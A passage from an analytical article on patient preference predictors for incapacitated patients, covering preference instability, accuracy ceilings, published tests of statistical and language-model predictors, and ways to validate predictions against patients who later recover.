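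The same thing happened within one study, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*. Its 104 patients chose between life-prolonging care and comfort care, and 81 percent gave the same answer a month later. Only 74 patients had a second monthly follow-up and 44 a third, and by the end 32 percent of the original group had changed their answer at least once. If the 19 percent chance of change in the first month had also applied at each later interview, about 35 percent would have changed. So these patients may have been no less stable later on, even though the share who had changed their answer rose from 19 to 32 percent.

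Murali and colleagues found a similar pattern across the 15 studies they rated as good. Each extra interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers, while the length of follow-up made no clear difference. Random variation would produce this pattern, because the share who changed would depend on how often researchers asked, not how long they waited. But 15 studies are too few to settle this, and the estimate for the time between interviews was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

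A doctor with an old record of a patient's wishes needs to know whether the latest answer still holds, and the share of patients who changed at least once doesn't measure that either. In the example with seven interviews, 62 percent of patients change at some point. If the only possible answers are yes and no, 56 percent still give the same answer at the last interview as at the first, because many change back. If instead each patient has a fixed leaning and the answers vary randomly around it, the first and last answers agree 85 percent of the time, however many interviews come between them.

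Some of the change, however, is not random. The review by Murali and colleagues includes studies that linked it to hopelessness, depression, a recent hospital stay and a poor understanding of the prognosis. In one, patients with heart failure who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move toward aggressive treatment. No study that examined age or gender found that either was associated with change. A PPP would normally have a patient's age and gender, but on this evidence they wouldn't help it identify patients whose earlier answers are out of date.

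### The dip after a stay in hospital

The psychologist Peter Ditto and his colleagues studied how people's answers about life-sustaining treatment changed after illness. They interviewed 401 people over 65 three times, a year apart, about four treatments in four imagined illnesses. They also interviewed 88 of them roughly two weeks after a hospital stay of more than 48 hours.

These 88 people wanted less treatment after leaving hospital than they had before. By the next annual interview, several months later, their desire for treatment had returned almost to its earlier level. The drop was larger for CPR and artificial nutrition and hydration than for less invasive treatments.

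Random variation would have moved some people toward treatment and others away from it, so it can't explain why the group as a whole moved in one direction. The shift didn't last, and anyone looking only at the annual interviews would have thought the participants were stable.

A predictor trained on annual surveys would therefore tend to overestimate how much treatment people want just after a hospital stay. Whether that counts as an error depends on which preference the predictor is meant to match. If a woman loses capacity two weeks after going home, the last preference she held with capacity is the one from just after her stay. But if she had recovered, she would probably have returned to her earlier view within months. Her answer after the stay may reflect what she had just learned about hospitals, or exhaustion.

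### Kim's limit on what a predictor can achieve

Rid and Wendler accepted that a PPP would never be perfectly accurate, but they did not include the patient's own inconsistency among the reasons. Their reasons were that its survey scenarios would not match every real case, doctors might be unsure how to classify a case, and relatives might give the program wrong information about the patient.

People agree with their own earlier answers only 60 to 80 percent of the time. In 2014 the psychiatrist and ethicist Scott Kim argued that this inconsistency prevents anyone from validating a predictor beyond the same range. It does seem odd to expect a program to predict a person's answer better than his own earlier answer does. If Kim is right, predictors have little room to improve on relatives, whose average accuracy already falls within that range.

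A predictor can match a man's answers more often than he repeats them. Suppose he would refuse a ventilator 80 percent of the times he was asked. Two of his answers agree if both are refusals (0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent) or both are acceptances (0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent), so he agrees with himself 68 percent of the time. His daughter, who always predicts refusal, is right 80 percent of the time. She scores higher because her prediction never varies, whereas both of the answers compared in a retest can.

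### How high the ceiling can be

The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor can reach when people's own answers vary. In a simple model that relates this ceiling to test-retest agreement, each person says yes to a question with a fixed probability *p*, independently each time. Test-retest agreement, *A*, is the average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)² across people. The best possible predictor always predicts each person's more likely answer, so the ceiling, *C*, is the average across people of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

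1. Call the larger of the two probabilities *m*. It is at least one half, so 1 − *m* is never greater than *m*.
2. One person's agreement is *a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)². Replacing one of the factors (1 − *m*) with *m* can't make this smaller, so *a* ≤ *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*) = *m*. Averaging over everyone gives *A* ≤ *C*.
3. Solving the equation in step 2 for *m* gives *m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2.
4. Plotted against *a*, this curve rises more and more slowly. For a curve of that shape, the average of *m* can't exceed the value of *m* at the average of *a*, a result known as Jensen's inequality. So *C* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

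Together these steps give

*A* ≤ *C* ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2.

| Test-retest agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Under this model, Kim's figure is the lowest possible ceiling. When agreement is 68 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent if everyone, like the man above, leans 80 to 20 one way or the other. It falls to 68 percent only if everyone is either completely settled or completely undecided. For example, if 36 people in 100 always give the same answer and the other 64 in effect toss a coin, the predictor is right about all of the 36 and half of the 64, or 68 people in total.

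Most groups of patients probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A committed Jehovah's Witness has a settled view on blood transfusion, while plenty of people have only a mild leaning about ventilators. Where the limit on accuracy is lowest, all the unavoidable errors concern people with no leaning at all, and it is hard to say that a wrong prediction fails them as it would fail the Jehovah's Witness.

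Researchers could find out which extreme a group is closer to, but they would need many interviews. In both examples with 68 percent agreement, 52 percent of people would give the same answer in all three interviews, so a third interview can't distinguish the two groups. A fourth would barely help. After seven, 21 percent of the people who lean 80 to 20 would have given the same answer every time, compared with 37 percent of the mixed group. Asking people how strongly they hold their preferences may be easier, as Rid and Wendler planned to do in their survey. If nearly all the changes came from people who said they hardly cared either way, the ceiling on accuracy would be near the bottom of the range.

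The ceiling applies to matching a single answer. If researchers asked the man about the ventilator three times and took his most frequent answer, that answer would be a refusal 90 percent of the time, and his daughter's expected score would rise from 80 to 90 percent. Repeating the question would not help with people who are equally likely to give either answer. So Kim is right that answers from one interview limit what a researcher can demonstrate, but more interviews can raise that limit for people who lean one way.

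A predictor's potential gain also depends on the gap between the ceiling and the majority baseline. In the cancer study, 53 percent of patients at first preferred life-prolonging care, so a stranger who always predicted it would have been right about half the time. Under the model, 81 percent agreement after a month implies a ceiling between 81 and 89 percent. That leaves someone who knows the patient room to improve on the stranger's accuracy by at least 28 points. When 95 percent of people answer a question the same way, there is almost no room to improve.

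### Remembered answers and real changes

The model assumes that people answer independently each time and that their leanings stay fixed. Either assumption can fail, and the two failures cause errors in opposite directions.

People who remember and repeat their earlier answers look more consistent than they are. Suppose a quarter of participants do this, and the rest agree with themselves 68 percent of the time. Measured agreement is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76 percent. A researcher using that figure would put the ceiling on accuracy between 76 and 86 percent, but the correct range is 68 to 80 percent if the people who remember have the same mix of leanings as the rest.

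When people really change their minds, measured agreement understates how accurate a predictor could be. Suppose nobody wavers on a given day, but 32 percent of people change sides between January and June. Agreement is again 68 percent. A predictor that knew what had happened to each person since January, and how that person would respond, could in principle get every June answer right. A program with only January's records could do no better than 68 percent if nothing in them showed who would change. A P4 built from old emails would face much the same limit, though newer information could raise it. If the target is a preference the patient held in January, before losing capacity, then what she would have come to think by June doesn't count against the prediction.

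Preferences formed on the spot cause a different problem. If patients with no view get the same form twice, with comfort care already ticked, they may leave the tick in place both times. Agreement and the estimated ceiling on accuracy would both be high, but a different form would have produced different answers. Researchers would notice this only if they changed the form between interviews.

A retest works best after people have forgotten their first answers but before they have changed their minds. For a healthy volunteer, this might mean waiting a few weeks. For some patients, there may be no such interval. Murali and colleagues cite a study of terminally ill people whose will to live, measured every 12 hours, rose and fell with their health and mood.

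### Accuracy divided by self-consistency

Some researchers now include people's inconsistency in the score. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans, and an AI interviewer talked with each of them for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a large language model and told it to respond as that person would to a set of tasks. These included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test and games played for real money. The participants completed the same tasks themselves twice, two weeks apart.

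The main measure was normalized accuracy, which is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own test-retest agreement. On the General Social Survey, the simulations matched 68.85 percent of participants' answers, and participants matched 81.25 percent of their own when asked again. The ratio is 0.85, which means the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as the participants' own second answers. Reporting that figure as plain accuracy overstates the simulations' accuracy by 16 points.

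The ratio does make some comparisons fairer. A score of 69 percent would be poor if people always repeated their answers, but excellent if they repeated only 70 percent of them. Park and colleagues also showed that the interviews helped, since simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a ratio of 0.71. Random guessing would have been right 27 percent of the time, a ratio of about 0.33.

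But a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a predictor is perfect, or even that it knows anything about the individual, as two invented cases show next to the real one:

| Case | Accuracy | Test-retest agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin, and the predictor guesses | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Everyone leans 80 to 20, and the predictor knows which way | 80% | 68% | 1.18 |
| Park and colleagues' simulations | 69% | 81% | 0.85 |

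If everyone answers a two-option question by tossing a coin, a predictor that knows nothing about them will be right as often as their own answers agree on a retest, so the ratio of its accuracy to test-retest agreement will be 1, which looks perfect. A researcher could therefore raise the ratio by including questions on which people have no settled view. If each person instead gives one answer 80% of the time and the other 20%, independently on each occasion, the ratio can exceed 1, because a predictor can be right 80% of the time while people repeat their own earlier answer only 68% of the time.

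The General Social Survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, so the formula for yes-or-no questions doesn't apply to them. The same kind of reasoning gives *A* ≤ *C* ≤ √*A* for any number of options, where *A* is agreement and *C* is the ceiling. With agreement of 81.25 percent, the ceiling would be between 81 and 90 percent. The simulations therefore reached between 76 and 85 percent of the best possible score, and 0.85 is the most favorable reading.

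A similar issue arises for the personality test, which Park and colleagues scored with correlations instead of the share of matching answers. They originally divided each correlation by the participants' own retest correlation. In a later version of the paper, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they also used Spearman's correction, a standard adjustment that divides by the square root of reliability. If a test has a reliability of 0.64, a perfect predictor's correlation with a single set of scores can reach 0.8. Dividing that by 0.64 would give 1.25, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

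The later version used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gave some simulations the participants' answers to other survey questions as well as their interviews. In one analysis, these simulations matched 73 percent of participants' answers, while the participants matched 80 percent of their own. The ratio is about 0.91, so the gap has narrowed since 2024.

Self-consistency also matters when researchers compare a predictor's accuracy across groups. In the later version, participants' self-consistency differed by 5.2 points between the most and least consistent political groups. The accuracy of the simulations that had both interviews and survey answers differed by the same amount. If a PPP were less accurate for one religious or ethnic group, its developers would need retest data to know whether the model was worse for that group or the group's answers were less consistent.

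The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with real money. In 2024, simulations built from interviews predicted choices in the games no more closely than those built from basic demographic facts. In the later version, the interview simulations were off by an average of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same error as predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played the games again, their own choices differed by only 0.21, so individuals had something stable about them that the model had not learned from two hours of conversation. These were small sums in artificial games, but choosing a treatment is also an action, and a predictor that matches stated opinions well may be no better than a stranger at predicting that choice.

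Relatives would look much better if researchers scored them this way. If about 30 percent of patients change their own answers, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports, patients agree with themselves about 70 percent of the time. Dividing the relatives' average accuracy of 68 percent by that 70 percent gives a ratio of 0.97. This figure is only a rough illustration, because the two percentages come from different patients, questions and intervals. A proper comparison would need patients to answer the same scenarios twice, a few weeks apart, while their relatives and a program each predicted the answers.

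## Tests of statistical and language-model predictors

Rid and Wendler formally proposed the PPP in 2014, and for the next decade researchers argued about it far more than they tested it. Refolo and colleagues searched for work on AI-based predictors and found 16 articles, half of them commentaries, which together contained more arguments against such tools than for them. Since 2025 several teams have built predictors and reported scores between about 70 and 87 percent. These scores are higher than the relatives' average of 68 percent, but the teams asked different questions of different people, so 80 percent in one study may be less impressive than 70 percent in another.

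### Swiss answers about resuscitation

The largest test was of the three CPR models mentioned earlier. Starke and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe. They designed each model for a different situation that a hospital might face:

- The simple model used demographic facts, such as age, sex, marital status and number of children.
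- The clinical model used information that an electronic health record would probably contain.
- The personalized model added richer information about what the person cared about.

In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, an AI researcher and an emergency physician discuss the study and give examples of these inputs. The medical inputs included smoking, body mass index, vaccinations and cancer screening. The personal inputs included how much people cared about not being a burden or not dying alone, how often they prayed, and how lonely or outgoing they were.

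The team scored the models by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four of them and had it predict the answers of the fifth, then repeated this until they had predictions for every group. Each model was therefore tested only on people whose answers it had not seen. The best average accuracy was 70.6 percent, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. According to Code & Cure, about 800 participants had a partner in the study, the partners were right about 58 percent of the time, and the simple model scored above 60 percent.

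Predicting "yes" for everyone would probably have been more accurate than the partners' predictions too. In what appears to be the same round of the survey, Meier and colleagues found that 65.2 percent of people aged 58 and over wanted CPR. Their sample was not identical to Starke's, and they weighted the answers to represent the Swiss population, so the share among Starke's 1,811 people may be a few points higher or lower. If it was about 65 percent, the best model was between five and six points more accurate than this rule, which uses no information about the patient. That is roughly 100 more correct predictions, which is unlikely to be luck but is less than half of the model's lead over the partners. The simple model may have been no more accurate than the rule.

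The partners' score is also hard to interpret because many of them answered "I don't know". Suppose 15 in every 100 did so and the researchers counted them as wrong. The partners who gave a definite answer would then have been right 58 times out of 85, or 68 percent. If the other 15 had simply guessed "yes", about ten of them would have been right, also bringing the total to 68 out of 100. A model that always has to answer benefits from such guesses. Most of the partners' disadvantage could therefore come from answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

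According to Code & Cure, demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions most, ahead of medical history and stated values. The personal information may still have helped, since the hosts recall that the model with all of it scored above 70 percent. But because demographics had the most influence, the study is weak support for personalized prediction. Earp and colleagues call Starke's work a "P4-like prototype" and note the irony that Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox had earlier criticized the P4. That label is generous, since Starke and colleagues themselves call the model a PPP. It uses none of the person's own writing and depends heavily on the kind of demographic information that led critics to ask for a P4.

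The study shows that a model can predict how older Swiss people will answer a questionnaire about CPR somewhat better than always guessing the majority answer. The question seems not to have specified where or why the person's heart stopped, so one respondent could have pictured a collapse on a ski slope and another the last week of a cancer. Cross-validation within one survey also can't show how well the model would predict answers in another country, or in ten years, when people may know more about the odds of survival.

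A prototype from Quebec illustrates how much a model's performance can depend on its inputs. *Éclairer la prise de décision substituée par des prédicteurs des préférences* (Bravo, Bernier and Trottier, 2026) used an existing survey to predict whether people would want medical aid in dying if they lost capacity. The paper describes the model's discrimination as excellent, meaning the model usually gave a higher score to someone who wanted this than to someone who didn't. Its inputs were age, sex, self-rated health, religious beliefs, and attitudes toward making medical aid in dying available to people without capacity.

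The attitudes are very close to the answer. A woman who thinks the law should never allow this is unlikely to want it for herself, and a hospital that knew her opinion would hardly need a model. But doctors treating an unconscious stranger would know only her sex, her approximate age and perhaps her religion, so the model's score without the attitudes is the relevant one for her.

### Language models and synthetic patients

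Early experiments with language models did not try to match any patient's answer. For *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* (2024), Nolan, Balch and colleagues invented 50 incapacitated patients who needed urgent decisions. They wrote five descriptions of each patient's values, using numerical rankings, questionnaires and short narratives. A language model read the case and the values and recommended what to do. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values, with the highest scores when the values were given as a short narrative. This was a useful check that models of that time could apply a written description of someone's values to a case. But the patients were fictional, so there were no real preferences against which to check the model's recommendations or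 the experts' ratings.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, on synthetic patients whose answers were known. The patients were based on a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways. Real patients with a history of cancer had chosen between treatments that varied in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. From these responses the team generated 50 synthetic patients, each with answers to 48 questions. GPT-4 read 28 of each patient's answers and predicted the other 20.

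The predictor was right 70.5 percent of the time when the 28 example questions were the same for every patient, and 69.9 percent when they were chosen at random. With only five examples it scored 53 percent, hardly better than a coin toss. With ten it scored 64 percent, and further examples added little. Cheng and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as comparable to that of human surrogates. That comparison isn't informative, because no surrogate tried to predict these choices, and the way such patients are made provides a better standard.

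The usual choice model gives each feature of a treatment a weight. Suppose an invented patient gives 0.6 points to each extra year of life and takes away 0.2 points for each $1,000 of cost. Treatment A offers three more years than treatment B and costs $4,000 more, so she values it 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 point more highly. If *d* is this difference, she chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)).

The formula makes her choose the better option most of the time, with some randomness to represent the inconsistency of real people.

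| Difference in value (*d*) | Chance that she chooses the better option |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

A predictor that knew all her weights would always predict the better option, and the right-hand column shows how often it would be right. This is the ceiling on accuracy for her answers, and a researcher who generated the patients from such a model can calculate it exactly. If most of the differences were around 1, GPT-4's 70.5 percent would be close to the ceiling. If most were around 3, it would be well below it. The table also helps explain Cheng's finding that GPT-4 did better on questions where the two treatments differed more. Any sensible predictor would do better on those questions because their answers are less random.

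Synthetic patients can show how many examples a model needs, whether question order affects it, and whether it can work out a set of weights at all. Their true preferences are known, and they never get tired or drop out. But they can't show that real patients choose in the way the formula assumes. A real woman with cancer may reject any treatment that would keep her in hospital during her daughter's wedding, or stop reading carefully after the thirtieth question. The formula keeps the average trade-offs of the people it was based on and leaves out anything it has no term for, so synthetic patients are simpler than real ones.

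The 50 synthetic patients may also have been too similar. In a follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as coming from homogeneous preference data and say it left open whether language models could predict individuals who want different things. If every patient has the same weights, GPT-4 can learn as much from a stranger's 28 answers as from the patient's own. The test then measures whether GPT-4 can work out what people in general want, which is what a PPP is meant to do.

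The follow-up addressed this with 605 synthetic kidney patients whose weights differed. Each made six choices between two donor kidneys, which varied in how long the patient would wait and how long the kidney would work well or poorly. GPT-4 predicted one choice from some of the others:

| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| Three | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
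| Five | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

One earlier choice reveals very little about a person, so most of GPT-4's 75.5 percent accuracy probably comes from preferences that nearly all the patients shared, such as wanting a kidney that lasts longer. A run with no earlier choices would have measured that directly. Four more choices raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, or about 27 of the 605 patients, and this gain is better evidence that GPT-4 learned something about individuals. With five choices, GPT-4's reported confidence averaged about 79 out of 100. That is close to its accuracy, but a matching average doesn't show that its confidence was lower for the predictions that were more likely to be wrong.

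Evidence from human respondents is less encouraging. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 of a respondent's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict the respondent's other decisions. The examples produced little or no consistent improvement. Yet a small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right about 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict a respondent's choices with that accuracy, but the language models failed to use it.

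The two kidney studies used different questions, models and respondents, so they don't directly contradict each other. Both would be easier to interpret if every test of a language model included a simple statistical model fitted to the same answers. Without one, nobody can tell whether a good score reflects the language model's abilities or just an easy task. The small network also shows that a predictor can be personal without being a language model. But it needs answers to questions much like the one it has to predict, and few incapacitated patients have left any.

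### Predictions as advice to surrogates

These studies tested predictors without letting surrogates use them. A test with surrogates could show how much the predictions improve surrogates' accuracy. Suppose, for example, that 20 patients each answer five questions about treatment. A language model given their answers to other dilemmas predicts 80 of the 100 answers correctly. Their surrogates predict 60 correctly on their own and 65 after seeing the model's predictions.

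A standard formula, Wilson's, gives the range of true accuracies that would fit each score:

| Predictor | Right out of 100 | 95% interval if all 100 answers are independent | 95% interval if they are worth only 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 71–87% | 67–89% |
| Surrogates alone | 60 | 50–69% | 46–72% |
| Surrogates with the model | 65 | 55–74% | 51–77% |

The last column is needed because five answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of five people. Suppose one of the 20 patients refuses every machine and says so in the dilemmas. The model will probably get all five of his choices right, but it has succeeded with only one person. Statisticians therefore divide the number of answers by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is how strongly the model's successes on the same person's answers are correlated. With five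 answers each and a *ρ* of 0.25, the divisor is 2, so 100 answers carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. If *ρ* were 1, they would carry only as much as 20 independent ones.

The model leads the surrogates by 20 answers, which is probably too many to be luck. The size of its lead among other patients is much less certain. Pairs who agree to join such a study may also be unusual, for example because the patients have clear views and like to discuss them. Like the Swiss study's score, this one should be compared with a majority baseline.

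In such a result, the small effect of the model's help would deserve more attention than the model's high score. If the surrogates had copied every prediction, they would have gone from 60 right answers to 80. They reached 65, a quarter of the possible gain. If each question had two options, and surrogates who disagreed with the model were equally likely to adopt its answer whether it was right or wrong, then they adopted it in about one disagreement in four. Even this gain could be due to chance. If they changed 11 answers, eight for the better and three for the worse, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 23 percent of the time.

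Surrogates could have several reasons for not following the model. A daughter who has known her father for 50 years may trust her own view over a program's predictions based on his answers to some dilemmas. She can't easily tell which of those predictions are wrong. Or, like many of the mistaken surrogates that Marks and Arkes studied, she may be reporting what she wants for him.

Nearly everyone who proposes these tools wants them to advise a surrogate and leave the decision to people. The patient's outcome then depends on what the surrogate decides after seeing the prediction, so in the example 65 percent is closer to the relevant figure than 80. Developers could raise that figure by making surrogates more willing to defer to the model, but then surrogates would also accept more of its mistakes. It would be better if surrogates deferred more often when the model is right than when it is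 wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to report how often surrogates switched from a wrong answer to a right one and how often they did the reverse.

### Whether a personal model can add anything

None of the published tests used the emails, blog posts and other personal writing from which a P4 would mostly learn. Marchegiani's dilemma for the P4 implies that such material would not help much. It requires a prediction to be close to what the patient would have chosen and to be based on evidence of the patient's own values. She argues that a P4 can meet both requirements only if the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, in which case the patient's family doesn't need the P4.

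A model trained on S's messages may hinder her family, because it learns patterns in her words but not whom she was writing to, when, or whether she was joking. Earp and colleagues had suggested training the model for longer on the most important material. Marchegiani replies that if someone already knows which messages are important, the family can read them instead.

If the records contain nothing relevant, the model can still be right by luck or through general patterns. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. The model might apply this pattern to a patient and happen to be correct. It would then be doing what a patient preference predictor (PPP) does, but with less reliable data and without a PPP's transparency about where the answer comes from.

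The search tool she prefers, the Patient Preference Retriever, would use vector search, which represents each passage's meaning as a list of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. A search about ventilators could find a message about being "hooked up to machines". The tool would sort what it found into evidence for and against the treatment, and the family and doctors would decide how much weight to give each passage.

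This would avoid invented statements, and a family could check the evidence for itself. But retrieval also requires judgments about which passages to show and which side each one supports. If the retriever finds three messages in which S said she would hate to be an invalid and misses the one in which she changed her mind, genuine quotations will mislead her husband. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a warning that applies to both tools, from the ethics committee of SIAARTI, the Italian society for anesthesia and intensive care, that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish.

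Many patients will fall between the two cases in the dilemma, because they left only weak clues. A woman may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but over ten years of emails she may have complained about every doctor who told her to rest, nursed her father at home, and given up a good job to avoid depending on her brother. No single message settles the question, and a search for passages about feeding tubes would find none of them. Whether a model can combine such clues into a prediction is something that researchers can test:

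1. Collect years of messages from volunteers who have capacity, and ask them about a set of treatment scenarios.
2. Remove every passage that directly concerns medical treatment.
3. Have a language model predict each volunteer's answers from the remaining messages.
4. Have the same model predict them again from age, sex and other demographic facts alone.
5. Give relatives the passages that a retriever finds in the full set of messages, and have them predict the answers too.

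If the model does better in step 3 than in step 4, the weak clues helped it predict. Otherwise, Marchegiani is right that the model can offer nothing specific to the patient without relevant statements. If the relatives in step 5 do better than the model with the full messages, her retriever is the better tool for patients who left statements.

The Swiss study is the closest to such a test so far. Answers about prayer, loneliness and being a burden are personal but not directly about CPR, and the model that included them appears to have scored higher than the one that used only demographic facts. This is modest support for prediction from partial evidence. But everyone answered the same questionnaire, so the evidence was much more orderly than the emails in a person's inbox.

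No accuracy score could resolve the other half of Marchegiani's objection. If a model predicted well by using what S's reading habits have in common with those of other people who refuse tube feeding, Marchegiani would still say that the prediction did not rest on S's own values. The PPP's critics and defenders had already had this dispute about evidence and reasons. A high score would give a stronger reason not to ignore the prediction, but it would not show whether using it respects S.

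### The dispute over the American simulations

No P4 has been tested, so the two sides have argued about Park and colleagues' simulations of 1,052 Americans. Earp and colleagues cite the simulations' accuracy of about 85 percent as a reason to expect that language models could also infer medical preferences. Marchegiani objects that the simulation model had a person's interview transcript in its prompt for every answer, whereas a P4 would be trained on the person's records in advance. She argues that years of records would not fit in a prompt, and that a model trained on them would almost certainly do worse than one prompted with the transcript.

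She is right that success with one method doesn't establish success with the other. But her own retriever could get around the problem of length by picking out the most useful passages, so that only those go in the prompt. Her prediction that training would do worse may be correct, but it also needs a test. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, giving language models examples in the prompt was the method that failed.

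Both sides also treat the figure as plain accuracy, but plain accuracy on the survey questions was only about 69 percent. The participants had also given a two-hour interview, which an unconscious patient cannot do. Earp and colleagues accept that applying such results to medicine would take further research, and they endorse another commentator's reply to the skeptics: "let's build them and find out".

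### Whether hospitals use these tools

No hospital is known to use a preference predictor to guide treatment as of December 2026. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), a review in *Critical Care*, found that none had been successfully implemented in clinical practice, nearly two decades after the first proposals. The review attributes this to poor design more than to low accuracy or ethical objections. Developers have tried to imitate an advance directive by predicting a few general preferences for use in every setting, but doctors face specific decisions that change over hours or days. For example, a prediction that S would have wanted CPR would not help her doctors decide about tube feeding six months after her injury.

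Nothing published since then suggests that this has changed. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. In August Bravo, Bernier and Trottier still treated clinical use as a later step. The National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a webinar series dated October 5 and 8, was meant to examine how AI is entering the care of seriously ill people. Its description mentions tools that identify patients who might benefit from palliative care, interact with patients, or assist doctors during consultations, but it does not mention predicting what an incapacitated patient would want. Belanger reported in 2025 that researchers in Seattle had planned a test with hospital patients, which is still far from routine use.

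The P4's developers are still changing it. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a "patient co-pilot" that presents people with medical scenarios and learns how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and not being a burden. It then suggests treatments for new scenarios and shows which values led to each suggestion. The developers observed 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype, but they don't give a baseline or the number of participants. Agreement from 13 out of 15 people would produce the same percentage. If participants saw the system's suggestion before making their own choice, some of the agreement may also be due to persuasion.

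A tool of this kind works with people who can still answer. Some commentators on the P4 have proposed that it also draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. Her corrections would show where the model had been wrong about her, but she would have to use the tool before she fell ill. A patient like S, who collapsed at 26 without leaving any instructions, would still need a prediction that nobody had checked with her.

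## Checking predictions with patients who recover

S will never be able to confirm a prediction, but some patients can. A man waiting for a risky heart operation can say what he would want if it left him with severe brain damage. A woman who comes out of a coma can say whether her doctors did what she wanted. Earp and colleagues propose using both kinds of answer to test predictors, in addition to the usual surveys. These answers are the closest researchers can get to the ground truth, but asking patients beforehand and asking them after recovery each leave out many of those who need a prediction.

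### Asking patients before they lose capacity

A study that asks patients in advance could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit people who will probably lose capacity soon, such as patients awaiting surgery that often causes delirium, or people with early dementia.
2. They collect the records that the predictor will use and add nothing written later.
3. They ask each patient about the treatments that doctors are most likely to have to decide on.
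4. The program and the patient's relatives predict the answers without seeing them.
5. If a patient loses capacity and regains it, the researchers ask again.

Earp and colleagues would also include people who turn out to have been close to losing capacity. A hospital could question every older patient on admission and later pick out those who lost capacity within a month. If this happened to 3 patients in 100, the hospital would need 1,000 interviews to get 30 useful ones, but the 30 would include people whose decline nobody expected.

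The main advantage of this design is that researchers have the answers before anyone knows who will survive, so patients who die count as much as those who recover. It also suits researchers who want to predict a patient's last preference before losing capacity.

The patient is still answering about something that hasn't happened, although a man who knows the risks of his own operation has less to imagine than a healthy volunteer. If he says on Monday that he would refuse months on a ventilator, and by Friday he can't breathe without one, researchers have an ethical duty to tell his doctors what he said. They can still hide his answer from the program, but they are then testing it on patients who no longer need a prediction. S, who was 26 when her heart stopped, would almost certainly never have been recruited for such a study.

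### Asking patients after they recover

In the other design, the program makes its prediction while the patient lacks capacity, and the researchers store it where nobody can change it. Doctors and relatives decide in the usual way. If the patient recovers, someone asks what he would have wanted, and the researchers compare his answer with the stored prediction.

The Seattle test that Belanger reported was planned for patients at Harborview Medical Center. A trauma hospital suits this kind of test because many of its patients arrive unconscious and some can answer questions weeks later. The researcher behind the project, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, is a computer scientist and, according to UW Bothell's *Creating digital familial bonds after life*, a research fellow in Harborview's surgery department. That profile mentions his work on predicting which critically ill patients will survive, which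 is different from predicting what they would want. The project has no known results as of December 2026.

Ahmad (2025) argues in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that wrongly recommending a do-not-resuscitate order is worse than wrongly recommending treatment. Interviews with survivors are least able to detect the first error.

### What survivors of brain injury say

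Several teams have asked survivors whether they approve of their treatment, but without testing any predictor. *Decompressive craniectomy for severe traumatic brain injury* (Honeybul, Janzen and colleagues, 2013) studied an operation in which surgeons remove part of the skull to make room for a swelling brain. The researchers started with 39 patients in Australia who were severely disabled or in a vegetative state 18 months after the operation. By the time of the study, more than three years after surgery, 7 had died and the researchers had lost touch with 12. The other 20 took part, some through relatives.

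*Long-term survival with unfavourable outcome* (Honeybul, Gillett and colleagues, 2014) reports on what appear to be the same 20 patients. Only 13 could say whether they would have agreed to the operation if they had known how they would end up, and 11 of them said yes. Of the 18 relatives asked, 10 would have agreed.

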